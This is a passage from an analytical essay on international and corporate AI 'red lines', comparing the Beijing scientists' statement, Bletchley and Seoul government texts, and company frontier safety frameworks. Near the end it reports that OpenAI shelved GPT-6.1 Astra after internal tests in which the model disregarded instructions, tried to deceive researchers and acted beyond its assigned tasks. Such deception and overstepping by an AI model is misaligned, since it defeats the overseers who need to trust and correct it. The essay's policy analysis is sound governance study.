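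The group hedged its position heavily. It did not think current models posed an existential risk, and it was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control. It also recognised that a pause would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round it. Even with these caveats, the group's position was stronger than anything governments jointly endorsed at Bletchley or in Seoul.

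Michelle Donelan chaired the roundtable on what developers should do. Its participants welcomed the companies' new safety policies but called them "just the baseline" and said they could not replace government standards and regulation. Six months later, Donelan presented the companies' own thresholds as their half of a shared task. Participants in another roundtable, led by the British government's chief scientific adviser, wanted off switches that nobody could remove. They also wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the companies that sell AI, as the scientists in Beijing later did.

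The UK Government's Chair's Summary goes further, listing several "more ambitious policies" that participants agreed to take up again at the next summits. One was that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until proven safe. They could apply this rule to all current models or only to those above certain capability levels, with those levels acting as "gates" before release. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Other suggestions were that governments should test models early in training and could set standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise its operators.

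The gates are close to what the scientists had asked for at Ditchley, where they wanted developers to satisfy regulators during training and again before release. But the hosts did not record who suggested the gates or how many people agreed, so the idea may have come from a single participant. The UK also published the roundtable summaries only as chair of the summit and noted that they were not government policy.

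The chairs' summaries of the second day's roundtables, published in a companion UK Government paper also called *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), do not mention limits or a pause. British ministers chaired these sessions, which dealt with skills, disinformation before elections and the potential benefits of AI in healthcare and public services. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out that the summaries of the first day's roundtables strongly highlighted the need for regulation in Britain, while Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that it was too early to legislate.

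### A scientific report that cannot recommend anything

Governments left Bletchley with a plan for a shared scientific report, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out the mandate. Bengio and his colleagues would summarise existing research on frontier AI, not produce new material. They would help inform policy but "not make policy or regulatory recommendations".

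The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the detailed rules in February 2024. Each country present at Bletchley could nominate one person to an advisory panel, as could the UN. The panel commented on drafts, but Bengio, as chair, had the final say over the scope, the writers and the wording. A panel member who still disagreed could ask for a footnote or an appendix. No government could therefore block a finding. This gave Bengio more freedom than the scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose report summaries governments approve line by line.

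The ban on recommendations probably helped to secure that freedom, because a government has less reason to demand control over a document that cannot recommend policy. But it also separated the official scientific work from the work on red lines, even though some of the same people did both. Bengio signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. In May he published the interim report, which more than 70 experts had helped to write. He noted in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that it made no policy recommendations, "as requested".

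The report is still useful to anyone who wants a threshold. It can show ministers how much help current models give someone trying to make a pathogen, although it cannot specify an acceptable limit. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", which Kris Yotam's wiki summarises in *International AI Safety Report*. Governments that act before the evidence is clear may impose useless safeguards, and those that wait may act too late. A red line is one answer to that dilemma, because it sets the limit before the danger arrives, but the report's mandate prevents it from recommending that answer or any other.

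### Testing without a consequence for failing

Fewer governments joined the plan to test models. On 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, met executives of the main Western AI developers and agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests would cover national security, public safety and serious harm to society. Governments also planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely.

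The leaders and executives did not agree on what should happen if a model did badly. Their statement does not require any company to delay a release, and no government said it would stop one. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised this gap the following spring. Still, the scientists' red lines depend on somebody outside the companies being able to measure what a model can do. The new British AI Safety Institute was a first step towards that, whether or not governments ever agreed on a limit for it to check.

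### The Seoul statement beside the Beijing lines

The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. They wrote about a "broad range of risks" without singling any out. The next day, ministers from those countries and 17 others issued a much more specific statement. Its important passages, in the text the Australian Government republished, are paragraphs 1.2 to 1.4, on safety, and W3, on the way forward.

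In paragraph 1.2, ministers recognised that governments should establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI in their own countries and promote outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. Governments should also work with companies, academics and civil society groups to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe. The part on evaluations resembles the Bletchley testing statement but is softer, with "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" replaced by "promoting credible external evaluations". If a developer skips the tests, a government has broken the Bletchley promise but may still have kept the Seoul one. However, 27 countries accepted the softer version, and only ten had accepted the firmer one.

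To find the point at which risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", a tester would first assess what a model could do with its safeguards removed. If the risks are severe, the model has crossed the threshold and needs safeguards. Somebody must then judge whether those safeguards are adequate. The ministers suggested considering how well the safeguards withstand attack, where the model will be used and how many people it will reach.

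Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 give examples of severe risk. The table compares them with the five lines in the Beijing statement by IDAIS.

| Beijing line, March 2024 | Closest wording from the ministers in Seoul, May 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". | A model could have the capability or propensity for "autonomous replication and adaptation" without "explicit human approval or permission" (1.4). | The danger is much the same. The ministers left out the building of new systems of similar or greater ability. |
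| **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly. | No direct counterpart. The nearest is a model that could "evade human oversight" (1.4). | A system could gain a great deal of influence in full view of its overseers. |
| **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. | A model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery (1.3). | Nuclear weapons and help to states are gone. Production, acquisition, use and delivery are new. |
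| **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own. | No direct counterpart. | Governments had named cybersecurity as a special concern at Bletchley. |
| **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other lines. | "Manipulation and deception" are ways in which a model could evade oversight (1.4). | The ministers did not mention a model that hides its abilities from testers. |
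| **Form of all five.** "No AI system should..." | Severe risks "could be posed" by certain capabilities. | A prohibition has become a description of a risk that safeguards can reduce. |

The last row matters most, because even if the ministers had listed all five dangers in the same form, they still would not have adopted a red line. They came closest in paragraph 1.4, where they acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous models. "Necessity" is a strong word, but they proposed to work with developers on safeguards such as meaningful human oversight, so they did not rule out building such models.

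The ministers' description of weapons risks was broader than the scientists' in some respects and narrower in others. The Beijing line concerns the design of a weapon, which is only one of the obstacles to using one. A model that helped a terrorist group buy precursor chemicals or spread an agent would fit the ministers' description more clearly than the scientists'. But the scientists wrote of "actors", which includes governments, while the ministers wrote only of non-state actors. A government that used AI to improve its nuclear weapons would therefore fall outside the ministers' examples of severe risk. For states, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting in line with existing law, including the chemical and biological weapons conventions and a UN Security Council resolution that requires countries to keep weapons of mass destruction out of non-state hands.

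Governments already knew about the dangers that the ministers left out. In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had issued voluntary guidance for AI companies, and all seven later signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks companies to test for nuclear and radiological dangers as well as chemical and biological ones, and for offensive cyber capabilities. It adds that cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system", which may help to explain why ministers didn't list them in Seoul. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who repair it, so governments may have been more reluctant to call that ability a severe risk than to say so of help with making nerve gas. Two years later, the scientists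 considered cyberattacks pressing enough to make them one of the two subjects of their London statement.

The omissions also don't prove that ministers rejected anything. Ministers wrote that severe risks "could" come from the capabilities they listed, and they planned to define more later. They could easily have added cyberattacks to the list. Adding power seeking would have been harder because nobody had a good test for when a system's influence becomes undue.

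### An ambition to have proposals ready for Paris

Ministers came closest to promising a limit in paragraph W3. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society groups to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

Even complete success would have meant only that officials arrived in Paris with a paper suggesting, for example, how much help with a biological weapon counts as severe. Governments could then have adopted, amended or postponed it. A threshold they adopted would have marked the point at which a developer needs safeguards, but governments would still have had to decide who checks those safeguards and what happens if they are too weak.

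The ministers did not make any country, committee or new safety institute responsible for writing that paper, and they set no interim dates. The scientific report, by contrast, already had a chair, a secretariat, a panel and written procedures. The ministers also wrote that they "resolve to work together" on future scientific reports, but only that they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds. The threshold proposals were not ready for the Paris summit, though the final scientific report was.

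It was also unlikely that people would agree within nine months on how much danger was too much, because they did not agree on what safety meant. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told reporters in Seoul that he had asked everyone he met what safety meant to them and had received a different answer from each, according to *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), an AFP report carried by The Star. He said that companies could not reach a consensus by themselves, and that if they did, he doubted it would be the correct one.

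The United States, however, already had a numerical threshold by the time of the Seoul summit. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to share the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could replicate itself or help non-state actors obtain biological weapons. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in its annotated copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), that the order left open what would happen if the government thought a company's safety measures inadequate, and that companies did not need approval before releasing a model.

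The order also shows why a number in an international text would have needed regular revision. Scharre cited leaked information that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold. He estimated that the computing power used for large models was doubling about every ten months, a rate at which developers would reach the threshold in about two years. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri warned that rules built on specific thresholds risk becoming outdated, although the order told the commerce secretary to update the figures. The ministers had taken on the harder task of jointly defining dangerous capabilities, which are not as easy to measure as computing power. They also lost the order as an example when Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced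 Artificial Intelligence* records.

The charge that governments broke a promise in Paris is therefore slightly too strong. They had set a date for the plan but put nobody in charge of it, and they let it lapse. The plan only just belongs on the "threshold promised" step of the scale. Dennis and colleagues were right that Seoul had produced something worth protecting, since governments had never before agreed to work on shared thresholds for frontier AI, but the agreement was fragile from the start.

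Some of the coverage made the plan sound much firmer. Computer Weekly reported in a headline that 27 nations and the EU were "to set red lines", but the ministers had only stated an ambition to develop proposals. The article's opening summary also changed the "severe" risks they wrote about to "unacceptable" ones. The term "red lines" was wrong too, because the ministers' thresholds called for safeguards without requiring a halt. The phrase may have come from Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing organisation METR, whom the article quotes on the need for international agreement on "red lines". Barnes was commenting on the companies' commitments and describing what she wanted governments to do.

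MLex, a specialist news service, avoided the term "red lines" but still used "commit" in its headline, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). AFP was closest to the text, reporting that countries had "agreed to work together" against threats including severe risks. The UK Government's press release also used "commit", but further down it correctly described the proposals as an "ambition".

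### China took part but did not sign

China endorsed the Bletchley declaration but was not in the group that agreed on testing the next day. In Seoul, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' day, according to CSIS. Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the discussion of safety, but China did not adopt the statement.

The clearest record comes from another participant, Japan. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) lists 19 governments as main participants in the ministers' sessions. All of them except China adopted the statement.

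It is not clear whether China refused to sign or the hosts never expected it to. MLex reported that China was "not part of the agreements", which fits either explanation. Two months earlier, Chinese officials had "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, so hostility to the subject is not the obvious reason. China's absence weakened the plan to work out shared thresholds, because China is one of the two countries that build the most advanced models. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, had accepted the companies' commitments the day before, and so had promised more than its government.

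### Where the ministers' wording came from

The case that the Beijing lines led to the ministers' statement is weaker than it looks, although the ministers adopted the statement ten weeks after the scientists published the lines, and the two texts share several ideas.

The best direct evidence is a speech that Brian Tse of Concordia AI gave in the ministers' session on safety at the Seoul summit, where he was one of ten representatives of academic and civil society organisations. According to Concordia AI's transcript, he told ministers about the five red lines that scientists had agreed on in Beijing and mentioned deception and autonomous replication, two of the dangers in paragraph 1.4. He called for an international network of testers to warn early when a system was approaching a line, and pointed out that Chinese state-backed institutes were already running some of the relevant tests.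 If a system crossed a threshold, he said, governments might require more safety research, assurances and human oversight "until proven safe".

Tse's proposal was less strict than the Beijing statement, which said that no system should have certain abilities. Tse described what governments should do once a system had them, which made the proposal easier to combine with the ministers' approach of responding to dangerous capabilities with safeguards.

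But Tse spoke on the day the ministers adopted their statement, and officials had probably settled the wording by then, as they did before the New Delhi summit. Nine of the countries that adopted the statement are not among the main participants listed in the Japanese record of the sessions, which suggests that agreement did not depend on what ministers heard there. This evidence is weak, since the list may leave out countries that sent junior officials or joined by video. Stronger evidence is that Tse also asked for the scientific report to cover the misuse of chemistry as well as biology, and the ministers' statement already covered both.

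Most of the wording that the two texts share was in government documents before the scientists met in Beijing. The scientists could still have influenced the drafters in the weeks after that meeting, because they had the contacts. Bengio was chairing the scientific report that ministers discussed in Seoul, and one of Tse's colleagues had helped to write it.

Biden's order of October 2023 covered models that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The ministers' passage on models that evade oversight through manipulation and deception is closer to that wording than to the Beijing line on misleading designers and regulators. The G7 code, from the same month, referred to non-state actors and to the "development, design acquisition, or use" of weapons, nearly the same activities as in paragraph 1.3. It also included models making copies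 of themselves among the risks for companies to consider. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self replication risk* called this a tacit endorsement of the controversial view that AI may pose an existential risk.

The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" came from model evaluators. It was in use in 2023 at the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit that tested models for their developers, and the team there later became METR, Barnes's organisation. The officials who set up the new safety institutes were working on the same kinds of tests, so they would have known the phrase without reading anything from Beijing.

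The similar wording on self-replication is harder to explain away. The scientists objected to systems that replicate without "explicit human approval and assistance", and the ministers wrote of replication without "explicit human approval or permission". Neither the G7 code nor the American order's passage on self-replication has such a qualification, so a drafter may well have had the Beijing text to hand. But the phrase is also an ordinary way to distinguish a system that copies itself from one that an engineer copies, and three shared words are weak evidence of borrowing.

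No official involved is known to have said publicly where the wording came from. Without such an account, the most likely explanation is that scientists, evaluators and officials were all drawing on the same ideas. The scientists may have made those ideas more respectable, especially because senior Chinese researchers had endorsed them, but that kind of influence is hard to detect in a text.

The ministers' omissions support this explanation. If they had been working from the Beijing statement, some of its more distinctive proposals should have appeared in the Seoul statement. The Beijing statement called for outright prohibitions, a red line on power seeking, a requirement that developers prove their systems safe, and access to world markets only for countries whose rules passed an international audit. None of these is in the Seoul statement. Everything the two texts share was already familiar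 to governments, with the possible exception of those three words.

The scientists called for their red lines again in Venice that September, which suggests they did not think governments had adopted them. Noema published their statement as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

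## Limits set by companies: the Seoul commitments and their record

By the time the scientists repeated their call for red lines in Venice, sixteen companies had promised to write limits of their own. That promise built on a request the British government made before Bletchley. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

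On the same day, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. It was quite demanding on paper. A developer would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The thresholds would be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. The developer would inform the government when a model met a threshold, and again before releasing the model.

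But officials called the guide a "potential menu" and wrote that companies would be "best placed to determine their applicability". They held back because they doubted that anyone could yet define a set of tests that would reliably detect every risk, and they expected companies to refine their thresholds as the science improved. Voters might have accepted something firmer. The government released a survey that day that asked people in nine countries whom they would trust with overall responsibility for making AI safe. In seven of those countries, the most popular answer was an AI safety institute.

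Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quickly compared the six policies with the 42 practices in the guide. Anthropic scored 82 per cent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75 each, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48. The reviewers gave each practice zero, one or two points, so small differences mean little. More usefully, they found that only Anthropic had published a policy on "responsible capability scaling", the part of the guide that covered thresholds and pauses. Microsoft referred to OpenAI's policy, which OpenAI had not finished.

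### What the companies promised in Seoul

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, companies promised to follow practices that had previously been offered as a menu. Under the text that the UK Government published, a company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds for intolerable risk, explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It also describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds. It continues to develop or release the model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below them. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company had to cover all of this in the safety framework due before the Paris summit.

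The company makes every decision in that sequence. Its home government may contribute to the thresholds or supply test results, but only "as appropriate". The company need only explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part. The commitments do not require it to tell a government when a model has crossed a threshold, although the British guide had suggested such notice seven months earlier.

Under one clause, the thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements" that a company's home government has joined, so governments could have had more influence on company policy by agreeing on thresholds among themselves. The ministers' proposals for shared thresholds never appeared, so the clause covered only older treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not define how much help from an AI model is too much.

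The companies also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. That is sensible while the science is young, but it also lets a company move a threshold that its model is approaching. Computer Weekly reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

### From the Beijing line to two company thresholds

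The scientists in Beijing wanted no AI system to substantially increase anyone's ability to design a weapon of mass destruction. The current frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind show what happened to that limit once companies were responsible for it.

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which summarises nine companies' policies, version 3.2 (April 2026) has two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could help produce "non-novel" weapons and the higher threshold if it could help produce "novel" ones. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections at the lower threshold, and to apply measures at least as strong at the higher one.

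Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using a model or stealing it. This standard is close to the Beijing red line, closer than anything else in Anthropic's policy, and it is broader in one respect because it covers causing harm as well as designing weapons. But Anthropic does not promise to meet it unilaterally.

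Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in April 2026, has a "critical capability level" for models that give people significant help, or "uplift", with these weapons. Below that level, the framework has another for significant but less than severe harm, and an alert threshold that warns when a model is approaching the critical level. It is hard to find out how much uplift counts. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared two earlier versions in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Google mentioned "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" in version 2.0. In version 3.0 it wrote of "uplift in reference scenarios", and a reader who does not know the scenarios cannot tell where the limit is.

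| Text | Limit on help with biological weapons | Who judges whether a model has crossed it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | No substantial increase in anyone's ability to design one | States, with the burden of proof on the developer | No such system should exist |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Whatever level the company deems intolerable | The company | Safeguards, or no development or release |
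| Anthropic, version 3.2 | Help in producing "non-novel" or "novel" weapons | Anthropic, with outside reviews of its risk reports | Existing protections or stronger ones |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A critical level of uplift | Google's own "appropriate governance function" | Recommended security measures, and a safety case before release |

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless version of the task. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship models it assessed. The leading developers did test versions of their models that had not been trained to refuse requests. These tests are a reasonable way to find out what a model knows, but they are weaker evidence of what a novice could do with that knowledge in a laboratory.

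Senior executives then decide what the results mean. Stelling and colleagues noted that under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination". OpenAI's leadership is "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". At most, governments usually learn of the result. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to notify an American government body when a model needed more than a basic level of protection. Google only "aims" to share such information, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

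In its framework of August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI defined a catastrophic event as one with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also set a numerical limit for its models on a test of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But it did not link particular safeguards to the limits, so an outsider can tell when a model has crossed one without knowing what xAI will do about it.

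### Who published a framework

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Four more companies had joined by then, making twenty. The UK Government updated its official list of signatories only three days before the deadline.

The nearest full count is from the following month, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, so about 60 per cent of the signatories had met a commitment that required only a document. xAI's document was still a draft.

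The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline. It checked whether each of the original sixteen companies had kept every part of the promise and found that most had not, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. Its count is compatible with METR's because a company can publish a framework that leaves out something it promised to include.

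Companies then stopped publishing frameworks. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight signatories without one, including all three Chinese companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had produced nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

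Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a safety framework by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting its evidence, even though its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had personally supported much stricter limits. He signed the Beijing red lines in 2024 and an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

The commitments carried no penalty for missing the deadline. Companies had a similar record on the pledges they made to the White House from 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on those pledges. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten averaged 40.7 per cent.

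That pattern is more encouraging than the overall numbers. The companies with the most capable Western models have mostly published frameworks, and a missing framework matters less if the company no longer builds frontier models. The serious gaps are at Mistral, Europe's leading developer, and in China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the French non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. No company reached 25 per cent on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept.

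The assessment uses a deliberately high standard, and it is unsurprising that companies in such a young industry score low against a nuclear operator's practices. More tellingly, a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

The study has two limitations. SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it graded, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third. It also graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that writes little would score badly, and a company could score well on promises it does not keep. Such promises are sometimes broken, as when xAI released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results it had promised to share.

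In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published grades from seven reviewers. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and Stuart Russell was one of the reviewers, so the panel was unlikely to grade generously. Its ranking of the main developers' frameworks is still close to SaferAI's.

| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade for safety framework, 2026 | Main changes to its terms |
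|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | Dropped its promise to pause alone; kept outside reviews |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards in response to competitors |
| Meta | 21% | C- | Weakened its pause pledge; added loss of control and figures for cyber tests |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Made its weapons threshold vaguer; added manipulation and misalignment |
| xAI | 16% | D | Replaced firm promises with "may"; dropped draft thresholds |
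| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No framework | D- | None to change |
| Mistral | No framework | F | None to change |

### Looser terms, and some tighter ones

The clearest case of a company loosening its terms is xAI. In its February 2025 draft, it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. Stelling and colleagues found that by August, xAI wrote that it "may" do things it had earlier said it would do. The draft also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework omitted them a month later. xAI may have had a good reason, but it did not publish one, although the Seoul commitments require companies to explain such changes.

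METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4, five of them from February 2026 or later. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally and published a long account of its reasons. It therefore followed the Seoul rule on transparency but gave up the part of its policy most like a red line. The Future of Life Institute reads what remains as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. In Seoul, the companies made no exception for what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute's index reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

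Under several frameworks, a company's limits or safeguards can now depend partly on its competitors' models. Google may consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from models rivals have already released. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to another company's model, but only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its own safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Meta's 2025 framework set the limit at a model that "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

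Meta's wording covers only models that would uniquely enable a harm. If another company had already released a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Meta could release one with the same ability without crossing its own line. Such a limit weakens once the danger has become real. The companies answer that a second model adds little risk if the first is already available, and that a developer who holds back alone loses customers without making anyone safer. That is true if the first model is freely available, but if its developer has put good safeguards on it, a second model with poor ones could add a great deal of risk.

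Other changes expanded the frameworks. Google extended its framework to cover models that manipulate people or pursue unintended goals, and risks from models it uses only internally. Meta added a section on loss of control and numerical results on cyber tests that help determine how it classifies a model. It still gave no specific thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, the danger that the scientists, the ministers and the companies had come closest to agreeing on.

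### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

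OpenAI's decision to give up a launch only weeks away, in a very competitive market, is the best evidence that limits set by companies can work. OpenAI was also responding to a kind of behaviour that the scientists in Beijing had worried about. Anthropic had similarly restricted access earlier in the year to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software.

But it would have been hard to predict OpenAI's decision from its published framework. The thresholds there describe what a model can do or help somebody do, whereas the reported problems with Astra concerned how it behaved. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. The same executives could have decided otherwise, since they can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. They also stopped a release but not the development of more capable models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2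 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

### Laws and accords built on company thresholds

The European Union has gone furthest in giving outsiders a formal role. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which developers can show they meet by following a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the regulator, the EU's AI Office, a framework that meets the code's criteria. Signatories still write the thresholds themselves, and they must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

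Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, so Meta must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Mistral has never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but as a signatory it may have given the AI Office a document that the public cannot see.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the wording reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify catastrophic risk. The company chooses the thresholds, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework. New York and Illinois have passed or drafted similar provisions on thresholds.

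California can punish a company for ignoring a threshold that no public authority has defined, so on the scale of receptiveness it has taken part of the last step without taking the one before it. This also gives companies a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise to take "appropriate" measures than a promise to halt at a stated test score. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

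The newest arrangement is a voluntary American one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies signed it with Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's confirmation, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The reported terms cover how companies organise and check their work but do not set a level of capability at which a model must stop, so for now the companies set their own thresholds.

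Auditors could still make a difference, depending on what they audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that a reviewer who grades vague promises as written has to rely heavily on interpretation. The alternative is to turn each promise into specific checks, as auditors do in finance, but the company or a firm it has hired would identify or design those checks. Anthropic already commissions outside reviews about once a year, and under version 2.2 of its policy they covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with that brief could truthfully report that a company had followed its rules even if its threshold for biological weapons was far too high.

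The US government has also shown that it can stop a model without a published threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend Fable 5, a model with more safeguards than Mythos, within days of its public release. The department cited national security and used export controls. A public authority had held back a model against the developer's wishes, which critics of the summits had said was missing. But the order was not a red line, because a developer cannot design a model to stay within a limit it learns of only when the order arrives.

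### Whether companies should set the limits

One argument for leaving thresholds to companies is that developers see a model's abilities first, employ many of the people who know how to test for them, and can revise a threshold faster than a parliament can. A number fixed in law in 2024 might already be useless. The promise in Seoul also probably persuaded some companies to write down limits they would otherwise have kept vague or private. One company had a published policy with thresholds when the Bletchley summit opened, and twelve had one by March 2025.

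Stelling and colleagues found the industry weakest at analysing and evaluating risk, where even a company that copied every best practice would score only 39 per cent. They suggest that good methods may not exist yet, in which case a regulator would also struggle to set thresholds. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies working out how to manage risk than to outsiders who want to hold those companies to account.

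Immature science cannot explain every omission, though, and some look more like choices. The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where the median score is 20 per cent and a company that copied the best of its peers would score 75. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company could appoint both without any advance in the study of AI. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

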